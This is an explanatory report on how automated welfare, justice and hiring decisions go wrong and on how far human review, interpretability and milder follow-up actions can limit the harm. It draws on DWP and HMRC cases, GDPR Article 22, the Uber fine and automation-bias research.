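# Human review, interpretable models and the consequences of error in high-stakes automated decisions

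## How automated decisions go wrong and where the harm can be limited

Automated decision-making is the use of an algorithm to make a decision about a person, or to help an official make one. The stakes are high when the decision can grant or take away liberty, income, care, work or custody of a child. Courts in parts of the United States consult scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and benefit agencies use similar scores to flag claims that may be fraudulent. Any such model will be wrong about some people, who may lose money or go to jail as a result.

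Institutions have three main ways to limit the harm from automated decisions. In human review, a person with the power to change the decision checks the model's output before it takes effect. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output, which may make its mistakes easier to find. Institutions can also keep the same model but change what they do to the people it selects, so that a mistake does them little harm. These remedies act at different points in a decision, so it helps to follow a real one from start to finish.

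### From data to outcome

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud among the requests. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in a public register of government algorithms, the model takes in data from the claim in real time and returns a score, which is the probability that the request is fraudulent. A request whose score passes a set threshold receives a flag.

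A flag affects the applicant only through the linked action, which is whatever the institution does because of the flag. Here DWP sends the request to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the request before any money goes out. The employee does not see the score or know that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group so that a referral is not in itself a sign of guilt. The outcome is that the applicant gets the money on time, late or not at all.

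Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* explains that lawyers use "automated decision-making" for systems both with and without a human step. A model advises if a person must act before its output has any effect, and decides if the output takes effect without that step. DWP says its model only advises, because an employee rules on every flagged request. That is true of flagged requests, but those that no fraud control picks out are approved automatically, usually on the same day. A low score helps settle these requests without human review, so in practice the model helps decide them. Few applicants will object to automatic approval, but undetected fraud also gets through this way.

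A minister told MPs in October 2026 that DWP does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). This wording is consistent with the advances model because a check before payment is not a fraud investigation, though the difference may matter less to an applicant waiting for the money.

A model can also check a decision that a person has already made. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the American food-assistance programme. A caseworker makes a preliminary decision, then a language model checks the file for discrepancies and flags them to a second official.

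### Right flags and wrong flags

Suppose an agency pays 10,000 benefit claims, 200 of them wrongly. Its model flags 80% of the wrongly paid claims and 10% of the correctly paid ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly paid | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correctly paid | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The 980 cases the model wrongly flags are false positives, and the 40 it misses are false negatives. Only 160 of the 1,140 flags are correct, or about 14%.

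Readers who meet this for the first time often suspect a trick, because a model that catches 80% of the bad claims and passes 90% of the good ones sounds decent. The cause is the rarity of what the model is looking for. Ten per cent of a very large group is many more people than 80% of a small one. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. Write *p* for the share of all cases that are truly positive, FPR for the share of negative cases that the model flags, FNR for the share of positive cases that it misses, and PPV for the share of flags that are right. Then

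FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

With *p* at 2%, FNR at 20% and PPV at 160/1,140, the right-hand side comes to 10%, as it should. If 20% of the claims were wrong instead of 2%, the same model would produce 1,600 correct flags and 800 false ones, so two in three flags would be correct.

Real systems vary a good deal. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab found that 21% of DWP's reviews of existing Universal Credit claims turn up a payment error, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, so the worked example's 14% is not absurd for this kind of work. The SNAP simulation assumes that 80% of flags are right. To reach 80% in the worked example while still catching 160 wrong claims, the model could flag only 40 correct ones, or 0.4% of them instead of 10%. An agency running a live system has to measure the share of flags that are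 right rather than assume it.

A relative figure can hide how often a model's flags are wrong. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which has the same title as the register entry, reports that the advances model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a control sample. It doesn't give the two rates behind that ratio. The model in the example is seven times better than picking claims at random (14% against 2%), but six in seven of its flags are still wrong.

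Raising the threshold means fewer wrong flags but more missed cases, and the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, points out that no calculation can determine how harmful each one is. Common software weights the two mistakes equally unless someone changes the setting, and leaving the default in place is also a value judgement.

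### What the harm depends on

For the people wrongly flagged, the total damage breaks down into three factors:

**harm from wrong flags = number of wrong flags × share that review does not catch × harm done by the linked action**

If the last factor means the average harm to the people whose wrong flags review missed, this is true by arithmetic. For example, if reviewers missed half of the 980 wrong flags and each missed flag cost someone £100 (both the half and the £100 are invented), the harm would be £49,000. Halving any one of the three factors would reduce it to £24,500.

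The harm from wrong flags depends on how often they occur, how often they go uncorrected, and how much damage each one does. Better data, a better model or a higher threshold makes wrong flags less frequent, and human review can correct those that remain. The damage depends on the action linked to the flag. A wrong flag that leads to an offer of advice does less damage than one that stops a payment. Interpretability can reduce the number of wrong flags if it helps the builders find and fix a fault in the model. It can also help reviewers correct wrong flags if they can see that the model's reasoning does not fit the case.

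A British case from 2025 shows all of these factors. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, which generally requires the claimant to live in the UK. It began matching claimants against Home Office travel data to find those who had moved abroad. The matching produced no statistical score, but a flag led to action in the same way. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each one. By April 2026 it had found 38% of the claimants ineligible. Another 59%, about 14,000 people, had either proved their eligibility or passed a check of payroll records.

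The wrong flags came largely from known gaps in the data. The Home Office records showed intended trips, so a cancelled holiday could look like emigration. They also covered only flights, so a family that flew out of Northern Ireland and came home via Dublin and the land border seemed never to have returned.

In a pilot the year before, experienced staff had checked payroll records for signs of a UK job before contacting anyone. That check removed 527 (27%) of the 1,938 people whom HMRC eventually treated as eligible. For the full rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the check too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. When it brought back a simpler version that autumn, the check cleared 5,327 people, more than a third of those wrongly flagged, but their payments had already stopped. Catching an error counts fully in the identity only if it happens before the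 action. HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making, since staff carried out the suspensions manually. That seems a fair description, and it shows that involving a person guarantees little if that person does not check what is likely to be wrong.

The linked action was also harsh. HMRC stopped payments at once and sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it changed all three factors by adding sea and rail data, moving the payroll check back to the start, and giving claimants at least a month to reply before any suspension. The National Audit Office gives no error rate for this second rollout, which began at just 50 new cases a week, so the effect of the changes is still unknown.

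The factors also affect each other. A team with time to review only 300 of the 1,140 flags in the worked example will catch a smaller share of the mistakes. Reviewers may also tend to accept the machine's output (automation bias). And an agency that makes the action following a flag less severe may then lower the threshold and flag more people, which undoes part of the benefit.

Institutions may be especially likely to neglect the third factor. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models an organisation that deters cheating through the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Many combinations deter equally well, but detection costs the organisation money, while the harm of a severe penalty falls partly on honest people whom it wrongly accuses. An organisation that does not bear this harm therefore checks less and punishes more severely than a planner who counts it.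 This result is theoretical and assumes that the harm grows faster than the penalty. Still, during its rollout HMRC tracked losses prevented but had no direct measure of what claimants went through, which is roughly what the theory would predict.

The identity leaves out the 40 missed cases. Their harm must be counted separately, as the number missed multiplied by the loss from each. Reviewing flags cannot reduce the number missed, because missed cases never reach a reviewer, but it can increase it. If reviewers wrongly clear 10% of the 160 correct flags, 16 more bad claims go through. An agency can learn about its misses only by examining cases that the model passed, and DWP sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests for this purpose. In criminal justice, a miss can mean that someone gets hurt. Russell thinks this gives officials an incentive to intervene too often, since the many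 small harms of over-intervention fall on separate individuals while one bad release upsets a whole community.

### The model's error, the claimant's and the official's

An error in these systems can be the system's or the claimant's. The matching system was wrong when it used travel data to mark a family in Northern Ireland as emigrants. If a claimant moves abroad and forgets to report it, the claimant has made the mistake, and a flag on that claim is correct. HMRC finds that most Child Benefit fraud and error arises because people have not reported a change in their circumstances. The 200 claims in the worked example are therefore described only as "wrongly paid", since some may be fraud and others careless mistakes. A correct flag can also do harm if the action linked to it treats a mistake as a crime, and the identity does not include that harm.

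Officials make mistakes with or without a model. *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (Civil Service World, 2026) reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has cancelled almost 200 fines issued between 2023 and 2025 because of procedural errors and insufficient evidence. The department has also promised to correct the records of 26,000 carers whom it wrongly listed as overpaid, partly because its own guidance was flawed. *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a press release from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, puts official error in 2024–25 at £1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments. The reviewers who correct a model come from the same workforce, and they can turn a correct output into a wrong decision.

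Keeping these errors apart is hard because agencies often use one to measure another. DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee then declines the advance, even if the employee wrongly turned down an honest applicant. HMRC's figures probably count some correct decisions as errors, because it let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably cleared some people who were not eligible. The figures also depend on when they are counted. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that at the end of December 2025 HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, or 71%. The later figure of 59% is lower in part because a resumed payment is not a finding of eligibility, and because HMRC took longer to confirm the ineligible cases.

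### What accuracy figures leave out

The model in the worked example gets 8,980 of the 10,000 claims right, an accuracy of 89.8%. A model that never flags anything is 98% accurate but finds no wrong claims. Developers therefore tend to report the AUC instead, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC is a better measure, but it also combines false positives and false negatives into one figure. Russell found validation reports for youth-justice tools that gave the AUC without mentioning either kind of error.

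A single figure also doesn't show who is affected by the mistakes. Chouldechova examined COMPAS, a score used in Florida to predict reoffending. A given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for black and white defendants, but among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants were rated high-risk. Her equation shows that when reoffending rates differ between two groups and flags are equally reliable in both, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In DWP's data, non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be flagged, and staff upheld the flags at about the same rate for both groups. Non-UK applicants were therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. DWP judges the concern minimal because the median delay for requests that are flagged and then approved is one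 day, but it plans to retrain the model. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into nationality discrimination in these checks and took no further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the advances model saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 refusals, and that a researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, questions on that basis whether the model is proportionate. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, would first ask whether a model predicts what the institution cares about. A model trained on past refusals may predict refusals very well, including the mistaken ones.

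Some objections to automated decisions do not depend on error rates. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because it breached the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, caution that the ruling depends on the circumstances of that case and settles little about automated fraud detection in general.

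## What counts as human review, and why it is required

HMRC said that its staff, not a machine, had suspended Child Benefit payments. Many laws depend on this distinction because they restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. An institution's legal duties can therefore depend on what one employee does between the system flagging a case and the institution acting on it. If staff suspend payments without first checking the records, whether that counts as review depends on how much the rules require of them.

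### Sign-off, discretion and meaningful review

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court cases on such oversight from around the world and sorted them by the principle each emphasises.

Twenty of the 41 policies are proposed or enacted laws that restrict decisions taken "solely" by automated means. Some, such as Kenya's, prohibit these decisions by default. Others, such as Brazil's, allow them but give the affected person certain protections. Twelve of the laws include a right to request human review after the decision. Read literally, these laws stop applying as soon as any person takes part in the decision, even an employee who clicks "approve" without opening the file. Critics call this nominal sign-off or rubber-stamping.

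Another 14 documents emphasise discretion, meaning the person must be free to depart from the score. Ten of these concern American risk-assessment tools. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, wrote that staff should override the computed risk where their professional judgement called for it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing on the basis that they kept discretion over how to use them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania also defends its Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child neglect and abuse, on the grounds that supervisors have full discretion over which reports to investigate. But an official who is free to disagree with a score will rarely have a reason to if they know nothing else about the case.

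The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" involvement. None defines the word precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. Weighing that information takes time, so a usable definition of meaningful review is review by someone with the authority, information, competence and time to depart from the output.

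Green thinks laws against "solely" automated decisions offer the weakest protection. In courts and child welfare, a person usually makes the final decision already, so these laws don't cover many of the algorithms that cause the most public anger. They may also encourage institutions to add a token reviewer to avoid the law. A right to ask for human intervention afterwards puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom will not know the right exists.

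### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known law of this type is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

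Regulators have tried to close the loophole left by nominal sign-off. EU data protection authorities wrote in their GDPR guidance that oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took the same view of decisions that a person merely rubber-stamps. In effect, they read the strictest of Green's three standards into a law that uses the weakest wording, but their guidance does not bind the courts.

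The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a loan applicant's score, and the bank turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also worried that a narrower reading would leave the applicant unprotected, because SCHUFA would escape Article 22 and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

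After this judgment, a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 when a human makes it, if that person nearly always follows the score. The court did not say how much reliance counts as strong, so it is unclear whether the article applies when an official departs from the score in one case out of ten. The court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

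Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions for allowing solely automated decisions. It would also have let organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the same decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. The EU's data protection regulators wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

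Member states seem to have sided with the critics. An early draft from the Council, which represents their governments, no longer contained the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the campaign network EDRi. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists several GDPR changes in that position, none of them to Article 22. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it has not yet done, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The present Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a text.

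### The Uber decision

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The case began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, the main finding was that Uber had deactivated drivers with a "complete absence of human intervention", temporarily if it suspected them of fraud, and temporarily or permanently if their customer ratings were low. These decisions affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn.

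According to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber's systems suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022 when, for example, the software flagged them for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Such systems rely on patterns in the data, and an honest driver avoiding a closed road might produce the same pattern as one inflating the fare.

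Uber disputes the decision and says it will appeal. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It also said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It contradicts the authority on customer ratings, maintaining that it never automated permanent deactivation. It considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says 126 were deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

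In arguing that fraud suspensions were brief, Uber disputes whether they were serious enough for Article 22 to apply, not whether a computer imposed them. A driver who lives from week to week may see the seriousness of a short suspension differently. The opportunity to dispute a suspension is a safeguard the GDPR requires for lawful automated decisions, but disputing a decision afterwards doesn't make the original decision a human one. The disagreement about ratings is factual, and the appeal may have to settle whether employees examined those cases. The figure of 126 drivers is more relevant to the size of the fine than to whether Uber broke the law. It covers one year and one ground for deactivation, and excludes everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud.

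The fine would be the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, but courts often reduce or overturn such penalties after years of appeals. The fine came six years after the first complaint. It doesn't compensate the drivers, so a Swiss group that helped them is now preparing a class action to seek compensation.

### Newer laws

The EU's AI Act avoids some of the difficulty with "solely" because it classifies systems by their purpose. Its high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and deciding eligibility for public benefits. According to the National Law Review, an employment system can be high-risk even where a human formally makes the final decision. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay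 aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This is close to Green's three elements, but Article 14 mostly concerns what the overseer is able to do. A system with a clear display and a working override button could satisfy it even if an overworked employee never pressed the button, and the Act sets no minimum time per case. These requirements do not yet apply to the listed high-risk uses. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

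Britain, by contrast, has relaxed its rules. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows solely automated decisions in most circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. So the strictest of the three standards is now in British law, but an organisation that fails to meet it can usually keep making the decisions if it offers these safeguards.

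Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO studied a group of employers and found that automated hiring needs more consistent human involvement. The ICO's draft guidance, on which it consulted until 29 May 2026, advises caution about letting tools make final decisions instead of only analysing candidates' data.

California has concentrated on the workplace. In 2025 its legislature passed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human reviewer would have had to gather other relevant evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and legislators took up the subject again in 2026 with SB 947. A duty to gather other evidence is easier to check than a duty to review "meaningfully", because an inspector can look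 for the evidence in the file.

### A clerk who approves flags in batches

Suppose the agency in the earlier worked example asks a clerk to deal with its model's 1,140 flags in one week. The clerk sees a list of names and scores, selects 50 at a time and clicks "approve", which stops the payments. Under the regulators' guidance, these decisions are solely automated because the clerk's part is a token gesture, although a literal reader of Article 22 could say that a person took them. The National Law Review also describes routine approval of a system's recommendations as unlikely to be enough. British law would probably class the decisions as solely automated too, though the agency might still be allowed to make them if it offered the safeguards.

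The case is harder to judge if the clerk opens every file, has the authority to reject a flag, and still approves nearly all of them. A high approval rate alone proves little, because a careful reviewer of an excellent model would also approve nearly everything. A careful reviewer's approval rate should be close to the share of flags that are correct. In this example only 14% of the flags are correct, so a clerk who approves 95% can't be examining them properly.

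The time available also helps show whether the clerk's check counts as human review. In a 35-hour week the clerk has less than two minutes per flag, which may be enough to look for a payroll record but not to read a medical file or telephone the claimant.

An agency might instead have the clerk check five files in each batch thoroughly and approve all 50 if those five look right. This is a reasonable way to monitor a model, since over many batches the agency would learn how often the flags are wrong. However, it is not review of the other 45 decisions, because Article 22 protects individuals and nobody has looked at those 45 people's circumstances.

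### A recruiter who sees only the top of the list

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications and has a model rank them. A recruiter reads the top 20 carefully and picks five people to interview. The recruiter's work on those 20 would count as meaningful review, but no one has read the other 480.

The employer could argue that the model only orders the applications and that the recruiter decides where to stop reading. This is convincing if the recruiter can see the whole list and sometimes reads further down, since a pile of paper applications also has an order. But if the software displays only 20 names, the model has in practice rejected the other 480 people, and the recruiter cannot correct a mistake about any of them. The SCHUFA judgment supports this second conclusion, because the outcome depends heavily on a score even though a person makes the final choice. In that case, however,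 a separate company sold the score, so it is less clear how courts will apply the judgment to an employer's internal ranking.

A ranking that fails the test of human review is not automatically illegal. Under the EU authorities' guidance, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need an automated shortlist, and may therefore be able to use the contract exception. Rejected candidates could then ask for a human to look at their application, but they would need to know that a model had rejected them.

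Under the AI Act, the ranking software will count as high-risk whether or not the rejections were solely automated. But the power to override an output does little for candidates the recruiter never sees. One remedy is to mix a random sample of low-ranked applications, unmarked, into the recruiter's pile, much as DWP sends its staff some low-risk requests for benefit advances. Unseen cases matter more in recruitment than at DWP, because job applicants the recruiter never sees get nothing, whereas benefit applicants whose requests aren't sent to staff get the money automatically.

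### Why require a person at all

The most common argument for human review is that a person will notice a model's mistakes. This is most plausible when the person has information the model lacks, as HMRC's staff did when they checked payroll records in the pilot. But the benefit came from the extra information, and a computer could perhaps have compared the same records.

The objection to requiring human review is that reviewers often miss a model's errors and sometimes overrule it when it is right, so adding a reviewer could even make decisions worse. Green would require an agency to justify its use of the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval before it starts. An agency without that evidence could not use the algorithm in its decisions, with or without a reviewer. This demanding standard would presumably block some algorithms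 that do better than the officials they assist.

**Human reviewers can consider individual circumstances.** In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), Reuben Binns bases the case for human involvement on individual justice, the idea that an institution should judge each case on its own merits. A predictive model can't do this, however accurate, because it generalises from earlier cases. More data lets it compare a claimant with a smaller and more similar group, but the result still describes the group. Suppose a mother misses three appointments because her child is in hospital. A model that counts missed appointments will score her like everyone else who missed three, and that score may be right for the group as a whole. A caseworker can hear about the hospital and see that the usual inference doesn't apply. This argument differs from the one about errors because it applies even when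 the model works as intended.

Human discretion makes decisions less consistent, because two caseworkers can hear the same story and decide differently. It also leaves room for prejudice. Green cites research from American courts in which judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Binns recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency. People also generalise, and a tired official with a stereotype in mind may take less account of individual differences than a detailed model would. The argument for discretion also applies only where a decision requires judgment. If a benefit starts at 66, nobody needs discretion to work out whether a claimant is old enough.

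**To hear the affected person.** People may care about being able to give their side even when it does not change the result. Studies that Green cites found that people tend to regard algorithmic decisions as less trustworthy and less fair than human ones, and find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. The Uber drivers' experience gives some idea of why. The Dutch authority's deputy chair said, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income."

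But a human decision does not always include a hearing. The DWP employee who reviews a flagged request looks at the available information and may never speak to the applicant, and officials decided many cases on paper long before anyone used a model. An institution could also automate the first decision and guarantee a prompt conversation with a person before it takes effect. For this purpose, the timing of the hearing probably matters more than whether a person or a model made the first decision. People also need to know the grounds for a decision before they can respond to it, and a human reviewer who cannot explain the score can do little to help them.

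One reason to require human review is to make someone answerable for the decision. A named official who has to sign a decision can give evidence about it to a tribunal, lose their job over it or feel ashamed of it, and a model cannot. The prospect of being questioned may also make the official more careful.

But the official who signs may have had no real control. Green warns that agencies and vendors can use human oversight to shift responsibility for a faulty algorithm onto the front-line staff who operate it. The batch clerk could easily be blamed in this way, because her name is on the approvals even though she did not choose the model, the threshold or the deadline. A regulator can also hold an institution responsible without any individual reviewer, as the Dutch authority did when it fined Uber.

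### Huq's case against a general right

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers similar reasons in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020): accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part, the wish for reasoned and individualised decisions, and the wider social effects of automation. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right to have a human make the state's decisions. Where machines decide badly or without adequate reasons, he thinks other remedies address the problem better. He tentatively suggests that the evidence favours a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

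Article 22 applies to accurate and inaccurate systems alike. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces, a right to a human decision could leave people worse off on average. That possibility is a serious challenge to justifying Article 22 as a way to protect them.

Calibration doesn't solve the whole problem either. A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 14% chance of an incorrect claim, about 14% turn out to have one. Suppose the model in the worked example gave each of its 1,140 flagged claims a score of 14%. It would be perfectly calibrated, and 980 of the people it flagged would still have done nothing wrong. Stopping payments on all 1,140 claims would be indefensible, and the agency would be at fault for how it used an accurate estimate. The agency has to either have someone look for the 160 incorrect claims before it acts or choose an action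 that does little harm to the other 980 people.

Huq argues against a general right, which leaves room for human review of particular decisions. Green takes roughly this position, accepting that a general right may be unwise but agreeing with Binns that decisions requiring ethical and contextual analysis need human judgement. On that view, a computer could decide whether a claimant's recorded income is above a fixed limit, while a social worker should decide whether a parent is neglecting a child. Many decisions involve both kinds of question. A caseworker may need to judge whether a couple who share a flat are living as a household, and a computer can then use the answer to apply the income limit.

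## Whether reviewers catch a model's errors

If an agency sends all 1,140 flags in the worked example to human reviewers, the reviewers must be able to tell the 160 wrongly paid claims from the 980 paid correctly. Laws on human oversight mostly assume that they can. Researchers have tested this ability in courts, hiring, lending and, most thoroughly, child protection, with conflicting results.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

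Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, without enough independent checking. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a clerk follows a machine's advice to stop a payment although the claimant's file shows that the claim is correct. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the usual example, the pilot of a highly automated aircraft who may rely on the cockpit's signals instead of looking for information.

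People also make the opposite mistake and override good advice. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for cases where someone stops relying on a tool after seeing it make mistakes, which can happen even when the person has clear evidence that the tool is more accurate than people are. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most studies of automation bias concern tasks such as flying or medical diagnosis, where there is a right answer, while most studies of algorithm aversion concern forecasts, such as next month's sales or whether a defendant will return to court. Any forecaster gets some cases wrong, so someone who watches a model will soon see it make mistakes, and may abandon it for their own judgement even if that is wrong more often.

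The catch rate, the share of a model's wrong outputs that reviewers correct, is therefore of little use by itself. A clerk who rejected every flag in the worked example would catch all 980 wrong ones but let through all 160 bad claims. A clerk who tossed a coin would reject about half of the wrong flags and half of the right ones. Reviewers help to sort the cases only if they overturn a larger share of wrong outputs than of right ones.

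### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight that laws require of them. He accepts that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions, but in the experiments he cites, when people departed from the advice, they usually should have followed it. They had trouble judging how accurate the algorithm's predictions were, so they followed some bad ones and discounted some good ones.

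When police in London tried out live facial recognition, officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, although nobody required them to follow the system. Facial recognition seems a favourable case for human review, since an officer can compare the face in the street with the one on file. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong.

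Training may not prevent automation bias. Green cites research in which it persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. A score can also influence people who do not simply defer to it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, when they saw a risk assessment. A judge might therefore give less weight to a defendant's job or children without noticing.

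Some official guidance warns that an algorithm's decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often. Green thinks this is the wrong remedy, and that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent correction, because people who override it often will probably make matters worse.

His conclusion rests partly on experiments in which volunteers made hypothetical decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that professionals may behave differently when they are judging a real allegation of child abuse. Field studies are therefore a better test, though they are harder to interpret.

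### Judges who depart from the score

Many American courts give judges a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. Judges often ignore the advice, so automation bias does not seem to be the main problem here. According to research that Green collected, judges in several jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Reformers had hoped that risk scores would sharply reduce the number of people in jail, but later studies found either a much smaller effect than that or none. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a consensus that this is largely because judges differ so much in how closely they follow the recommendations.

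A tool's effects can also be less fair than its scores when reviewers follow the scores unevenly. Alex Albright found that the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants in Kentucky grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black.

These findings support Green, but the evidence from courts is mixed. In Maryland, officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, which let researchers compare how judges responded to correct and incorrect recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. So judges did catch errors, mainly those that would have hurt the defendant. In *Better Together?*,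 Grimon and Mills (2026) cite research on bail by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang both as a reason to worry about judges' overrides and as evidence that experts with extra knowledge of a case can partly correct an algorithm's bias.

The methods limit what one can conclude. Several studies, including Stevenson and Doleac's on sentencing, measure what changes at a particular cut-off in the score. This isolates the effect of the advice well, but only for people near the cut-off. Imai and colleagues' randomised trial of a bail score in Dane County, Wisconsin, involved only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, so the result could reflect that judge's habits as much as the tool.

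### Hiring and lending

Court records don't show how judges would have responded to a better or worse tool. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre varied the quality of an AI system's recommendations in an experiment where bank staff and human-resources professionals from Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions. Participants were as likely to follow a system that ignored fairness as one programmed to be fair, according to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025).

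The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but participants' own prejudices still had some influence. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers conclude that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

Discrimination is an especially hard error for a reviewer to see. If a model advises a loan officer to reject a woman with a middling income, the advice looks reasonable, and the officer cannot tell that the model would have accepted a man with the same income. The bias shows up only when someone compares many decisions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to stop discrimination, but weaker evidence about mistakes visible in one file, such as an income with a missing digit.

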